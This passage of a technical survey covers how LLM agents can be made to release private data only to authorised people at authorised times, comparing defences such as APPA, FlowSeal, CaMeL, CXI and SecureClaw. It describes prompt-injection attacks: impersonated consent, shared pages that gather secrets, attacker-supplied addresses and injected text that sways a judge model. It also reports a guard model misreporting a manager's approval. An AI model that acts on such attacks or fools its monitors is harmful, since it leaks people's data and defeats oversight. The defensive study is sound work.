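The system must be sure that a decision to release information came from someone with the authority to make it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* examines an earlier defence that instructed the model to ask the data subject for consent and check who sent the reply. In one attack from that line of work, Emily sends a message in Mark's name agreeing to the disclosure, then follows up as herself. The defence withstood most such attempts, but the model could judge the sender's identity only from the conversation.

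Who may authorise a release can depend partly on the channel through which the request arrives. *Who Can Declassify?* (Lux and Mantel, 2008) describes a video store that lets preferred customers have a film before the bank confirms payment, but only at the vending machine in the shop, because the store doesn't trust its website's login enough. A program that checks for preferred status but not the channel breaks this policy, since input from the website can then trigger the release. Lux and Mantel require that a party that the policy bars from initiating a release can't cause one by anything it does. Ana's agent can treat a request she types in her own session as hers, but not an email signed "Ana".

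### Checking the recipient

After someone with authority agrees that Lee may have the dates, the agent must still send them only to Lee. A message may also have several recipients with different rights. In one scenario that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote to test APPA, an agent is asked to combine an HR file and a finance file about a merger, email the result to the chief financial officer and copy in the controller. The officer may read both files but the controller may not, so the agent should send the email to the officer and withhold the controller's copy.

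Reader sets need a correct label on every piece of data. FlowSeal also sorts recipients into three groups. It always allows writes to trusted recipients, always blocks writes to untrusted ones, and runs its model-based content check on writes to unknown ones. Such a registry is easy to maintain but coarse, because a supplier whom the company trusts with delivery dates should not also receive salaries. In FlowSeal, an owner's consent promotes the recipient to "trusted" for the records it covers. An implementation has to limit the promotion to those records, or Ben's consent to the dates would also allow E2.

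*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker, Sentinel, that looks up facts about each recipient that the agent may not have. Sentinel blocks a send if the recipient's status is no longer active, as with a contact who has left the supplier. It allows a document marked HR-only to go only to a recipient with an HR role. By default, the recipient's scope must cover the document's, but documents marked as suitable for partners are exempt. Lee could receive E1 if someone had marked it that way, because the marking would be an advance decision to declassify it.

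If the agent is working on a project and the chosen contact has the same name as a project member, Sentinel requests clarification instead of blocking. Suppose Ana's address book contains one Lee at the supplier and another in a competitor's sales office. Both are active external contacts, so a check on status and scope alone would pass either.

#### Groups, lists and shared pages

The members of a group address can change between approval and sending. Ana might approve an email to the list "harbour-suppliers" on Monday, when it has three members, and an administrator might add a fourth on Tuesday. A check on the address alone would miss the new member. APPA allows a deployment to register trusted lookups that fetch a group's current members. One of its test scenarios shares a project document first with a steering committee's list and then with a list for the whole finance department. If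 the mail server expands the list after the check, there is still a small risk that the members will have changed. The monitor could avoid this by sending to the individual addresses it has just looked up.

A release sometimes goes to a channel that several people can read. Myers and Liskov give the example of a shared printer. The label on the printer's channel has to name everyone who can read the output, or data leaks even though the program followed every rule. A supplier's shared "orders" mailbox and a shared document are the same kind of channel. In one of the attacks in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes, and Jane's agent fills in what it knows about Mark's health. The agent never addresses a message to Emily, but she can read the page. A recipient check for documents therefore has to use the document's access list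 and run again if someone later widens that list.

Group membership can itself be confidential. Arden and colleagues point out that a website which shows photos only to a person's friends may reveal the friend list through its decisions. An agent can also reveal membership when it explains a refusal. For example, "I can't send this to Priya because she isn't on the merger team" reveals that there is a merger team and that Priya isn't on it.

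#### An address from the user and an address from an email

Ana chooses the recipient if she types Lee's address herself, but if the agent takes the address from E3, the stranger may have chosen it. Girrens and Wang stress that this attack needs no hidden instruction, because the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still send the information to a destination the attacker supplied.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, tracks this difference. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program before any outside text arrives. A quarantined model handles the outside text and can't alter the program. CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy that checks these records. An email tool's policy can require that every recipient may read the content and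 that the address comes from a trusted source.

Because the policies are specific to each tool, they can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't. Girrens and Wang consider it a drawback that security then depends on every policy being correct and complete. A careful rule for email would not help if the calendar tool had no rule, since an invitation to Lee can include the same dates in its description.

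A rule that accepts only addresses typed by the user would also be too strict. In another of APPA's scenarios, the user asks the agent to confirm receipt of a whistleblower's complaint to the person who submitted it, and the address is in the complaint. The user has authorised the reply without knowing who will receive it. A policy can allow this by naming the field from which the address must come, provided that only the person who submitted the complaint could have written to that field.

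### Ruling on one exact call

When a recipient fails the reader-set check, APPA can ask an authority to allow that one call. The authority may be a fixed rule, a human reviewer or a second language model. The deployment declares a mandate for each authority in advance, which limits, for instance, which recipients it may approve or how far it may relax a requirement for trusted data.

When the agent proposes sending the Harbour email, the monitor works out which label the conversation would have after the call. The reader set is {Ana}, so Lee fails the check, and the monitor reports which routes could clear the block. If the agent chooses to seek a ruling, the monitor gives the authority the exact call, including the recipient and the text. If the authority approves and its mandate covers the case, the monitor records the ruling and makes the call in a single step. The label stays {Ana}. Sending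 the same summary to Lee's colleague, or a corrected version to Lee, needs a new ruling.

Working out the label in advance matters for tools that read and send data in a single call. Suppose the conversation so far may go to internal and external readers, so its label is {internal, external}, and a tool fetches an internal file and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that checks only the current label allows the call because the label includes external readers. APPA first intersects that label with the file's readers, which leaves {internal}, and blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

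Kravchenko and colleagues prove a theorem about releases without a ruling. In every run:

- A call that fails a release requirement goes ahead only by using up rulings that cover the failed requirements for that exact call.
- A ruling changes neither the label nor the record of completed effects that later checks consult.
- The log matches every such call to its rulings, and these give no authority to any later call.

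The proof relies on two features of the design. The monitor creates and consumes each ruling within the step that makes the call, so no unused ruling remains. Labels can only become more restrictive, so a recipient who failed the check before the exception still fails it afterwards. A corollary is that even if an attacker controls everything the model reads, the model can't forge a ruling, enlarge a mandate or alter the call after approval. The attacker can therefore obtain at most what some mandate already allowed an authority to approve.

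How useful this is depends on the mandates. If a second model may approve any email to any supplier, an attacker who gets that model to approve an email obtains the release, and the theorem guarantees only that the release appears in the log. APPA can require several rulings for one call, so a company could require approval from both Ben and HR before a summary of E1 and E2 goes to Lee. But APPA's labels are plain reader sets, which don't record that one restriction came from Ben and the other from HR, so whoever writes the policy has to build that in.

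The evaluation covers 6,600 runs on two benchmarks with three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of security tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the other benchmark, Bench-Corp, which covers office work of the kind described above. Half of the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data. APPA's protections were on in 1,320 of the runs.

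| Benchmark | Task designs | Runs with APPA's protections on | Tasks completed, by model and prompt | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 24 | 720 | 64.2–76.7% | 0 |
| Bench-Corp | 20 | 600 | 87–91% | 0 |

The attacks can succeed against a less strict system. On Bench-Corp, a permissive version of APPA completed 90 to 92.5% of the tasks, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in 30 to 35.5% of its runs. The protections therefore reduced task completion only slightly on this benchmark. That result depends mostly on the agent having a way to continue after a refusal. When the researchers removed the mechanism for acting on the routes that the monitor reports, Luna's completion rate fell from 88% to 35%, still with no successful attacks.

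Zero successful attacks in 1,320 runs would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent, but they repeat 44 task designs. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove attacks impossible. They tested one policy per system, and Bench-Corp is built around the mechanisms that APPA provides. FIDES completed 36 to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let 26 to 35% of attacks succeed, but this is weak evidence about FIDES in general because the policies they wrote for it didn't express several of the benchmark's conditions, including exact recipients and outside approval. On AgentThreatBench with the standard prompt and DeepSeek, one FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA (72.5% against 64.2%), and attacks on it succeeded in 0.8% of runs.

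A smaller test, not included in the totals, measured whether data reached only the people entitled to it. APPA withheld all 30 deliveries to people who weren't entitled to the data and completed 24 of 30 to people who were. In the other six, the agent used the wrong tool to reply or reworded a required acknowledgement. Both FIDES configurations blocked all 60 deliveries because their policies didn't assign each record its own set of permitted recipients.

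## Where a release may happen: the components trusted to declassify

Once Ben has agreed that Lee may have the delivery dates, the agent could send them in an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web request from a script it writes. It could send the salary by the same routes. A policy on where releases may happen lets only one component release information and closes every other route, so a reviewer can concentrate on that component.

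Sabelfeld and Sands use a short program to show why such a policy is useful even when another policy already limits what may go out. Here h is secret, l is public, and the escape hatch permits the release of h × h:

if true then l := h × h else l := declassify(h × h)

The program releases exactly what the escape hatch permits, so it satisfies delimited release. But the marked part never runs, because the release happens in the ordinary assignment before it. If a company logged every release at the marked point, its log for this program would be empty.

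Sabelfeld and Sands divide "where" policies into level locality, which restricts how data may move between security levels, and code locality, which restricts which points in the program may release anything.

### A declassifier between the mailbox and the mail tool

Flow rules are normally transitive: if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. Intransitive noninterference drops this assumption. In its standard example, data may flow from the secret level to a declassifier level and from there to the public level, but not directly from secret to public. For Ana's agent, the permitted path is

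mailbox → declassifier → mail tool → Lee

with no arrow from the mailbox to the mail tool. Everything Lee learns about the mailbox must then have passed through the declassifier.

Once the planning model has read E1, it is on the mailbox side of this diagram. It may give a draft to the declassifier but not to the mail tool. Passing the draft to a second agent doesn't lift this restriction if labels travel with messages, as they do between processes in *Agent libOS*.

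Ensuring that no direct path exists is hard, because a monitor that checks tool calls may miss a network request from a script the agent has written. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the monitor at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs, where tool calls and scripts both arrive as file or network operations. The check adds about two milliseconds to each operation. The design assumes that the agent has no other channel to the outside. It also treats the connection to the model's provider as internal, so the provider has to be trustworthy.

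### Marked points in the code

Code locality applies to the text of a program. Suppose a developer writes the Harbour task as three lines:

draft := model("Summarise this email", E1)
payload := declassify(draft, Lee)
send(Lee, payload)

Only the second line may release anything. Without it, the program would have to satisfy noninterference.

A level policy by itself lets any part of the program hand data to the declassifier. A code policy is narrower, because a calendar routine with no marked line can't release anything. Sabelfeld and Sands describe work by Mantel and Sands that combines the two. It lists exceptions to the normal flow rules as pairs of levels and allows them only at marked points in the code. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) gives a recent example of code locality for integrity, a type system in which only a function called "rate_limit" may downgrade data marked as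 untrusted.

A program can leak a secret through its choice of which marked line to run. In this example from Sabelfeld and Sands, square brackets mark the permitted releases:

if h = 0 then [l := h₁] else [l := h₂]

Suppose the agent's code sends Lee the delivery date if the new hire earns more than 80,000, and the project status otherwise. Lee is allowed to see either item, but if he knows the rule, he can infer from the item he gets whether the salary is above 80,000. Mantel and Sands reject such a program unless it also declassifies the result of the test, while a definition by Dam allows it. The stricter definition suits agents better, but is hard to apply when the test happens inside a language model, where no compiler can inspect it. A developer can avoid the problem by deciding, before the model reads E2, which items Lee will get.

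Marking the points where a release may happen protects little if the model can place those points freely. In Garby and colleagues' language, the planning model writes code that can include endorsements. A plan without endorsements has to obey the policy even if an attacker controls the model, provided that the developer has labelled the sources and put checks on the sensitive tools. In the two attacks that succeeded in their tests, the plan endorsed untrusted data, which let the data pass those checks. But the planner writes its endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, and the surrounding program can restrict them. The same precautions make sense for declassification.

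Neither kind of locality limits what a release can contain. A declassifier that returned its input unchanged would satisfy both, so security depends on what the declassifier does with the text it receives.

### Extracting and redacting with fixed code

The simplest declassifier for the Harbour summary is a program that finds the delivery date in E1 and discards everything else. This works if Ben always puts the date on a line that starts with "Delivery". If he writes "we've slipped by two weeks", the program finds nothing and Lee gets no update.

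Redaction starts from the full summary and removes whatever looks private, so it tends to release too much, whereas extraction tends to release too little. A pattern can catch "84,000" but not "at the top of the pay band". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* criticizes pattern-based detectors for this, and adds that methods which compare numerical representations of meaning do badly on short or restructured text.

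Code can also trim the arguments of a tool call. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a component that intercepts each call after the model fills in the arguments and before the tool runs. It works best if the tool's description specifies the minimum information the tool needs. Otherwise, it relies on which arguments are required and which are optional. For an email, that might remove an unnecessary attachment, but it would keep the required body, where a salary is most likely to appear.

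The main advantage of fixed code is that the wording of an email can't influence its decisions. *CAGE* (2026) tested this for decisions about whether an agent may act, using gates that receive only typed values and never the accompanying text. In a run with qwen3.6, injected text changed 80 to 83% of the undefended model's decisions and none of the gates'.

### Checking a value that a model proposes

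A model can find a date that fixed code would miss, and code can then check the date. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes a system, CXI, that divides the work in this way. A model may propose a value from untrusted text, such as the path of a file named in an error log. The value remains untrusted until a piece of trusted code has put it into a standard form, checked it against a trusted copy of the relevant state, and issued a typed release. The release records:

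- the type of the value;
- the sources it may come from;
- the field it may fill;
- the declassifier and validator that handled it;
- its provenance, meaning the data that influenced it.

Each release is valid for only one destination field because the same string can have very different effects in different fields. An agent can reasonably use a path from an error log to choose which file to repair. If the agent put the same path in the field that selects a deployment target, whoever wrote the log would have control over the deployment. If a release were valid everywhere, an attacker could get a value approved for a harmless field and then have the agent use it in a dangerous one.

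Prose is not released this way because code can check whether a path exists in a repository but has no comparable check for a paragraph. The agent may still copy the paragraph into a free-text slot, such as the body of a comment, where it carries no authority. The copy keeps its provenance, so if another agent reads the comment later, the text counts as untrusted again.

In 400 episodes of coding work, agents using CXI completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised action reached a tool. In the remaining episodes, 73 outputs could not be parsed, 61 actions received no authorisation for their effect, and 35 authorised actions failed to solve the task. A separate test of 100 workflows found no false refusals in 270 steps, but the policies for these workflows already declared the values the agent would need. Writing such policies is error-prone. An audit covering 24 tools and other endpoints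 initially found 18 problems, nine of them of high severity. The problems included releases with no destination and overly broad free-text slots.

CXI controls whether untrusted text may influence an action, which is endorsement, although the paper calls it declassification. It therefore doesn't keep data secret. CXI would let the agent copy all of E1 into the body of an authorised email to Lee, because text in the body carries no authority.

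To protect confidentiality with this design, a developer would have to add the permitted reader to each release and remove the slot for unrestricted prose. For Harbour, the model might propose "12 May". Trusted code would check that this is a date in the coming year and appears in E1, then issue a release for the delivery-date field of a form addressed to Lee. The code can't confirm that the model chose the right date. If Ben also mentioned the latest delivery date the company could accept, that date would pass the same checks.

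### Asking a second model about the text

A declassifier for free text has to judge meaning, so some systems use a language model. FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses one when the recipient is unknown. This separate model is given the protected records and the proposed output but not the agent's conversation, so a recipient can't influence it with a persuasive message. It outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could reveal something about the records.

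The paper proves that no content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge model wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof does not establish how often the judge makes this error, which has to be measured. It also covers only records that someone has registered as protected. In one failure, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered, so the judge had nothing to compare it with.

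The experiments simulate a person whose data is at stake, an agent that holds the data, and a recipient who tries to obtain it. Three existing benchmarks supplied 105, 378 and 571 scenarios, and the researchers ran each of the 105 three times. They used eight sets of attacks, including three new ones that disguise the request as ordinary work or separate it from the disclosure. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-R1 judged what had leaked. To measure utility, they rewrote the 105 scenarios as harmless requests.

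FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the sensitive items, depending on the attack. The table gives results for one of the new attacks and for two tests in which the researchers replaced the judge's verdict with a fixed answer.

| Defence | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The most useful of the prompt-based defences | 31.8% | 75.9% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
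| FlowSeal with every verdict "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| FlowSeal with every verdict "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |

The judge prevented nearly all the leaks and lowered utility by seven percentage points compared with approving everything. In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was 34.7% with PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence, and zero with FlowSeal.

These utility figures come from tasks that required no private data, such as giving general advice on supporting someone's mental health. But Ana wants a summary of a protected record, and FlowSeal's check blocks all such summaries.

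A "SAFE" verdict therefore corrects an overcautious label more than it releases private data, because it means that the output contains nothing from the protected records. Disclosing a record still needs its owner's consent. The paper tested this in a setting where disclosure was the right outcome and the owner agreed whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal completed 32.7% of these disclosures, while four prompt-based defences completed between 61.0% and 85.6%. The paper attributes the gap to FlowSeal's agents asking for consent less often.

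### May a model's approval release data?

Ana needs a judge that instead checks whether the draft contains only what she asked the agent to send. Such a judge could approve a summary of the dates and block one that mentions the acceptable delay. Researchers disagree about whether its approval should be enough to release the text.

Each position corresponds to a different rule. Let P mean that the fixed policy permits the send, D that it leaves the decision open, and J that the judge approves.

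| Role of the judge | The send goes ahead if |
|---|---|
| Veto only | P and J |
| Limited power to grant | P, or (D and J) |

Hempel and colleagues let a judge, by default a language model, approve some actions. Their policy decides most actions itself and holds the uncertain ones for the judge, who can't overturn the policy's refusals. When a held action would change files, the agent continues on a private copy, so the judge can see what the agent did next before deciding. Kravchenko and colleagues also let a model approve a release, within the limits of its mandate.

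*Agent libOS*, by contrast, doesn't let classifiers authorise a release. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for a similar restriction in systems that improve themselves using a model's verdicts. It accepts that an evaluator that is occasionally wrong can still be useful, but warns against giving it final authority over an optimiser that runs thousands of times, because the optimiser will find the evaluator's errors and build on them.

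The argument also applies to releases if the agent can rewrite a blocked message and try again, as FlowSeal's agents can. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2% of bad drafts. If its errors were independent, the chance that it would approve at least one of ten bad drafts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This is only a rough estimate, because rewrites of one message are too similar for the errors to be fully independent, but it is a good reason to limit the number of attempts.

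An earlier, correct approval can also mislead a judge. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gave model-based guards a series of similar items in which they could release one but had to withhold a later one. Some guards released both. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reported that two large refunds had a manager's approval when only the first did. A judge that had approved Monday's dates for Lee could make the same mistake with Tuesday's email. FlowSeal's judge is less exposed to this error because it doesn't see the agent's earlier conversation.

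The strongest evidence for letting a model grant releases is that it reduces false refusals. With the judge, Hempel and colleagues' system completed 85.1% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, about the same as an undefended agent. It completed only 42.7% when it instead refused everything the policy left open. Letting the judge grant releases did not measurably weaken security, since attacks succeeded about equally often in both versions (2.7% with the judge, against 47.0% for the undefended agent). However, AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent do something the user never asked for, so these results provide little evidence about how often a judge would miss a sentence that discloses too much in an email the user did ask for.

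A veto-only judge doesn't have to refuse every uncertain case, because a person can decide those cases. The agent would then send Ana's summary, but only after she had looked at it.

The two rules differ most if injected text controls the judge. Under the veto rule, an attacker who forces every verdict to "yes" gets only what the fixed policy already permits. Forcing every verdict to "no" stops the agent from sending anything but leaks nothing. If the judge can grant releases, a forced "yes" releases everything in D, so the damage depends on how much the policy leaves to the judge.

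An attack on the judge is realistic if the judge reads material that outsiders can write. PrivacyChecker's judge reads the record of the agent's actions, and in the live test, wording on a page controlled by the attacker led it to classify a forbidden disclosure as permitted. FlowSeal's judge avoids this by seeing only the records and the output, but the paper excludes prompt injection from its threat model, so the low leak rates it reports don't measure resistance to text addressed to the judge. Restricting the judge to a one-word answer limits what it can reveal, but an attacker who changes that word can still get a forbidden disclosure approved.

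Isolation also means that FlowSeal's judge doesn't receive the user's request, so it has no basis for approving a summary the user wants. A judge that grants releases needs the request. For Harbour, Ana's system could give the judge only the request she typed, E1 and the draft. If the model that writes the draft is given only E1 and the request, the stranger's text never reaches the judge.

This would make a limited power to grant releases defensible for E1. A wrong approval could reveal Ben's remark about the delay to Lee, and at worst all of E1. The policy would keep E2 outside D, so no verdict could release the salary.

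## When a release is allowed, and how often

Suppose Ana's company wants Lee to have the Harbour dates only after he has signed the supply contract. The agent can pick the right content, recipient and declassifier and still send the email a day too early. A permission can also last too long. An agent that keeps Ana's approval from Monday may reuse it a month later, when the dates have changed.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe several kinds of "when" policy. Some require that an attacker cannot work out the whole secret in a feasible amount of time. Others require that the chance of learning anything stays below a small constant. The most useful policies for agents make a release depend on another event, such as a payment or a sign-off.

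### Waiting for an event

In Lux and Mantel's video store, a website customer gets a film only after the bank confirms the payment. *Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy* (Li and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of an auction that keeps each bid secret until bidding ends and then makes it public. A line of code that prints a bid to a public channel is secure only if it runs after bidding ends.

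Chong and Myers write such conditions into the label of the data. As Hicks, Swamy and Tsang (2007), in *Toward Specifying and Validating Cross-Domain Policies*, explain, these labels have the form

ℓ →c p

The data starts at level ℓ, and a program may declassify it to p when condition c holds. One label makes a secret document unclassified from 2010 onwards. Another keeps a document secret until a function reports that it is anonymous. Since p can be another label with a condition, one label can describe a series of changes. For E1, the company could write

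{Ana, Ben} →signed {Ana, Ben, Lee} →announced everyone

A program releases data through the test "if declassify(e) then s₁ else s₂". The program runs s₁ if the label permits the release and the condition holds at that point, and otherwise runs s₂. In Ana's agent, s₁ could send the email and s₂ could save it as a draft.

Chong and Myers prove a property called noninterference until conditions c₁, …, cₖ. A program must satisfy noninterference for a piece of data until it has performed the declassifications that these conditions allow. This protects the dates before Lee signs but does not limit what the agent sends him afterwards. Hicks and colleagues point out that such properties do not show how often a program releases the data.

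Li and Zhang also allow changes in the other direction, so the company could let Lee read the dates while his contract runs and exclude him when it ends. Their labels distinguish a change that happens once from one that reverses whenever the condition does. However, a label that changes once doesn't limit the agent to one release, because the agent can send Lee any number of emails about the dates after the change.

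The condition may itself be confidential. If the agent emails Lee only after the finance director approves the budget, Lee learns from the email that the budget has been approved.

### Permission for one send

A one-shot release permits one send of one payload to one recipient. To enforce it, the monitor needs a rule about the log of past events, which past-time temporal logic can express with two operators. *Reelay* (2026), a framework for checking such rules while a system runs, includes both:

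- Y φ, "previously φ", is true at a step if φ was true at the step immediately before.
- φ S ψ, "φ since ψ", is true at a step if ψ was true at some point and φ has been true ever since, including at the current step.

Let release(r, m) be the event in which someone with authority permits payload m to go to recipient r. The monitor then allows send(r, m) if

r ∈ readers(m), or Y(¬send(r, m) S release(r, m))

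where readers(m) is the set of people who may read all of m's sources. The first condition covers sends that need no exception, such as the dates from E1 going to Ben. The second requires that, at the previous step, the log contained a release of m to r and no later send that had used it.

Suppose m is "Delivery is due on 12 May". Ana releases it to Lee once, and the agent tries to send it twice.

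| Step | Event | ¬send(Lee, m) S release(Lee, m) | The same formula with Y in front | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads E1 | False | False | |
| 2 | release(Lee, m) | True | False | |
| 3 | Agent searches the calendar | True | True | |
| 4 | send(Lee, m) | False | True | Allow |
| 5 | send(Lee, m) | False | False | Block |

The table shows why the rule needs "previously" (Y). At step 4 the agent is sending m, so "no send since the release" is already false. Without Y, the rule would block every send that depended on a release. With Y, the monitor at step 4 checks step 3, when the permission was still unused. At step 5 it checks step 4, when the agent used the permission.

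Releases don't accumulate under the formula. If Ana approves m twice before the agent sends anything, the agent still gets only one send. To get a second, it needs a new release after the first send.

The rule would be simpler but much weaker if it used "once", which means that something happened at some earlier point. Suppose Ana releases m, and the agent then adds the salary from E2 to the text, producing a new payload m′.

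| Next send, after release(Lee, m) | Rule: some approval happened earlier | Rule: someone released this payload to this recipient earlier | One-shot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| m to Lee | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| m to Lee again | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| m′ to Lee | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| m to Lee's colleague | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |

The weakest rule allows the salary to be released because its log entry records that an approval took place, but not what was approved. Including r and m in the event fixes this, and the "since" operator then prevents the second send. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against verified policies, offers "previous", "once" and "since". It can restrict them to events with the same user, conversation or resource, so that viewing one order doesn't count as viewing another. For releases, restricting the rule to the same conversation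 would be too loose, because m and m′ come from the same conversation.

The monitor also needs a rule for when a message counts as sent. If the mail server stops responding halfway through, nobody can tell whether Lee got the email. *Agent libOS* reserves a release before the call and uses it up when the call succeeds. If the runtime can certify that the operation never started, it may restore the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, the release counts as used and the runtime does not retry automatically, so Lee may not get the email, but he won't get it twice.

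The one-shot rule blocks the second copy even though Lee already knows the date. Li and Zhang show that security policies differ on such cases. The policies they call persistent allow information that an observer already has to be released again after the rules tighten, while transient policies forbid this. The one-shot rule is transient in this sense, which is sensible for email because other people may have gained access to Lee's mailbox since the first message.

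### Expiry and withdrawal

Time limits require a version of "since" that measures elapsed time. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) gives the example of a duty to notify users within 30 days of processing their data:

¬(¬notify S(30,∞) process)

The formula is false if the system processed data more than 30 days ago and has sent no notification since.

A release needs the opposite limit, because it must be recent. Adding that limit to the "since" in the one-shot rule leaves a gap. Suppose Ana's permission is valid for 24 hours, she gives it on Monday, and the agent does nothing more until it sends the email on Thursday. The step before the send is the release itself. At that step the release was zero hours old, so the rule would accept a permission that expired on Tuesday. The monitor has to measure the age at the time of the send:

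Y(¬send(r, m) S release(r, m)) and O[0, 24 h] release(r, m)

where O[0, 24 h] means "at some point in the last 24 hours". To let Ana change her mind, the rule can replace "no send" with "no send and no withdrawal".

Existing tools can check conditions of this kind on agents' logs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor called MonPoly checked a log of 20 events in a smart building, 13 of which were relevant to the rules. It flagged all six violations and cleared the other seven actions. In one violation, the agent opened a damper four hours before starting a compressor, but the rule allowed a gap of at most three hours. The researchers wrote the log themselves, so the test shows that the tool can express such rules but doesn't show how it would perform in a real building.

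### Twenty answers about a calendar

The one-shot rule applies to each payload separately, so it doesn't stop Lee from asking about Ana's 20 calendar slots one at a time. The 20 replies are different payloads, and each can have its own valid release. If any pattern of free and busy slots is possible, each answer rules out half of the remaining patterns. After ten answers, 1,024 patterns are left, and after 20, Lee knows the whole calendar.

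A rate limit only slows this down. One rule in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. Under the same limit on calendar answers, Lee could complete the grid in just over two days.

*PlanTwin* (2026) uses a cumulative limit instead. It adds up what the system has disclosed about an object, such as a file or a calendar, and blocks any release that would push the total over the object's threshold. If each newly revealed slot counts as 1 and the threshold is 5, Lee can learn about at most five slots, however long he waits. The paper presents this as a practical local rule, not a full guarantee, and how much the rule limits disclosure depends on the values someone assigns.

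A budget with a stronger mathematical basis can be too restrictive to use. In *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), a ledger deducts nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits of information) from the budget for each answer. The researchers planted a secret code with a million possible values, or log 10⁶ ≈ 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the upper bound on the probability of disclosing the code was 0.34. With 16 nats, the bound no longer ruled anything out, although the system never revealed the code in tests. The median answer used 10 nats, so a budget small enough to give a guarantee would restrict most ordinary answers.

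Early disclosure can be a bigger problem than accumulation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs for up to 20 turns. In the measurements of agents' behaviour, 311 runs disclosed a protected value, 188 of them for the first time between turns 1 and 3. Only 69 first did so in the last ten turns, and the researchers found no evidence of sustained accumulation. But they counted the first appearance of a protected value, which would miss the calendar attack, where no single answer contains the grid. The study still shows that a budget can't make up for a weak check on the first few messages.

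### SecureClaw's bound on repeated summaries

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proves a bound for a series of releases. When a tool returns protected data, a trusted gateway stores it and gives the agent's runtime only a reference ID and a short summary for planning. The runtime, which an attacker may control, therefore receives the release. The bound does not cover what an outsider like Lee learns from an email.

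The bound describes a guessing game. For each of n authorised reads, there are two possible secrets, a left one and a right one. A hidden coin toss decides whether the runtime gets summaries of all the left secrets or all the right ones, and it tries to tell which. Its advantage is how much more often it answers "right" when the secrets are the right ones than when they are the left ones. An advantage of 0 means the summaries don't help, and 1 means the runtime can always tell. With Lᵢ and Rᵢ as the two secrets for read i, the theorem is

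advantage ≤ min(1, Σᵢ Δ(D(Lᵢ), D(Rᵢ))) + 2 (min(1, qN/2^κ) + ε)

D(v) is the summary of v. Δ is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Δ is 0 if both secrets lead to the same distribution of summaries, and 1 if they never lead to the same summary.

The last part covers a runtime that tries to guess reference IDs. Here q is the number of guesses, N is the number of valid IDs, κ is the length of each ID in bits, and ε allows for IDs that are not perfectly random. Ma and Schmid require at least 128 bits, which makes the chance of a correct guess negligible. Even with a million guesses and a million valid IDs, qN/2^κ is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

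The distances add up because the proof switches one summary at a time, from left to right, and each switch can increase the advantage by at most that summary's Δ. If every Δ were 0.05, the advantage would be at most about 0.5 after ten reads, and the bound would be useless after 20. The proof also requires that a summary carry no hidden information from earlier reads. To meet this requirement, SecureClaw, which replaces email addresses with numbered placeholders, restarts the numbering at each read.

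In practice, one read can use up the whole bound. The rule-based core of SecureClaw's summariser always gives the same output for the same input, so Δ is either 0 or 1 for any pair of secrets. Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs that differed in one sensitive place. Δ was 0 when the sender's address changed and 1 whenever the free text within the first 512 characters changed. The average was 0.287, which they describe as a diagnostic and not an upper bound. If Ben puts the delivery date in his first sentence, two versions of E1 with different dates have a Δ of 1.

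In the calendar example, the sum for two grids that differ only in slot 7 is 0 until the agent reveals slot 7 and 1 afterwards. The sum therefore shows whether the runtime can distinguish two given grids, but not how many grids are still possible.

### Minimum-Necessary Communication

Xu and colleagues' protocol, Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), combines a budget with a choice of message and restrictions on later use. The application's developer supplies a finite set of candidate disclosures for each task. When the task is scheduling a meeting, these might be the full reason for someone's availability, a redacted summary, a statement that a time slot works, or one selected slot.

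Each disclosure has a contract c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ). For the Harbour dates, it could look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Purpose | Planning the delivery |
| r | Recipient | Lee |
| F | Permitted fields | Delivery date and status |
| ℓ | Lifetime | Until delivery |
| φ | Permitted onward destinations, including logs | None |
| μ | Whether an agent may store it in memory | No |

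MNC first discards candidates that break the contract, such as a copy of E1 with Ben's remark about the delay. It then discards candidates that aren't sufficient for the recipient's task, such as the word "late", which doesn't tell Lee when to deliver. Finally, it selects the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. If both the date alone and the date with the status are sufficient, it would normally send the date alone.

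"Minimum" here means the least risky sufficient item on the developer's list. If the list contains only a long summary and the full email, MNC may send the long summary even though one date would be enough.

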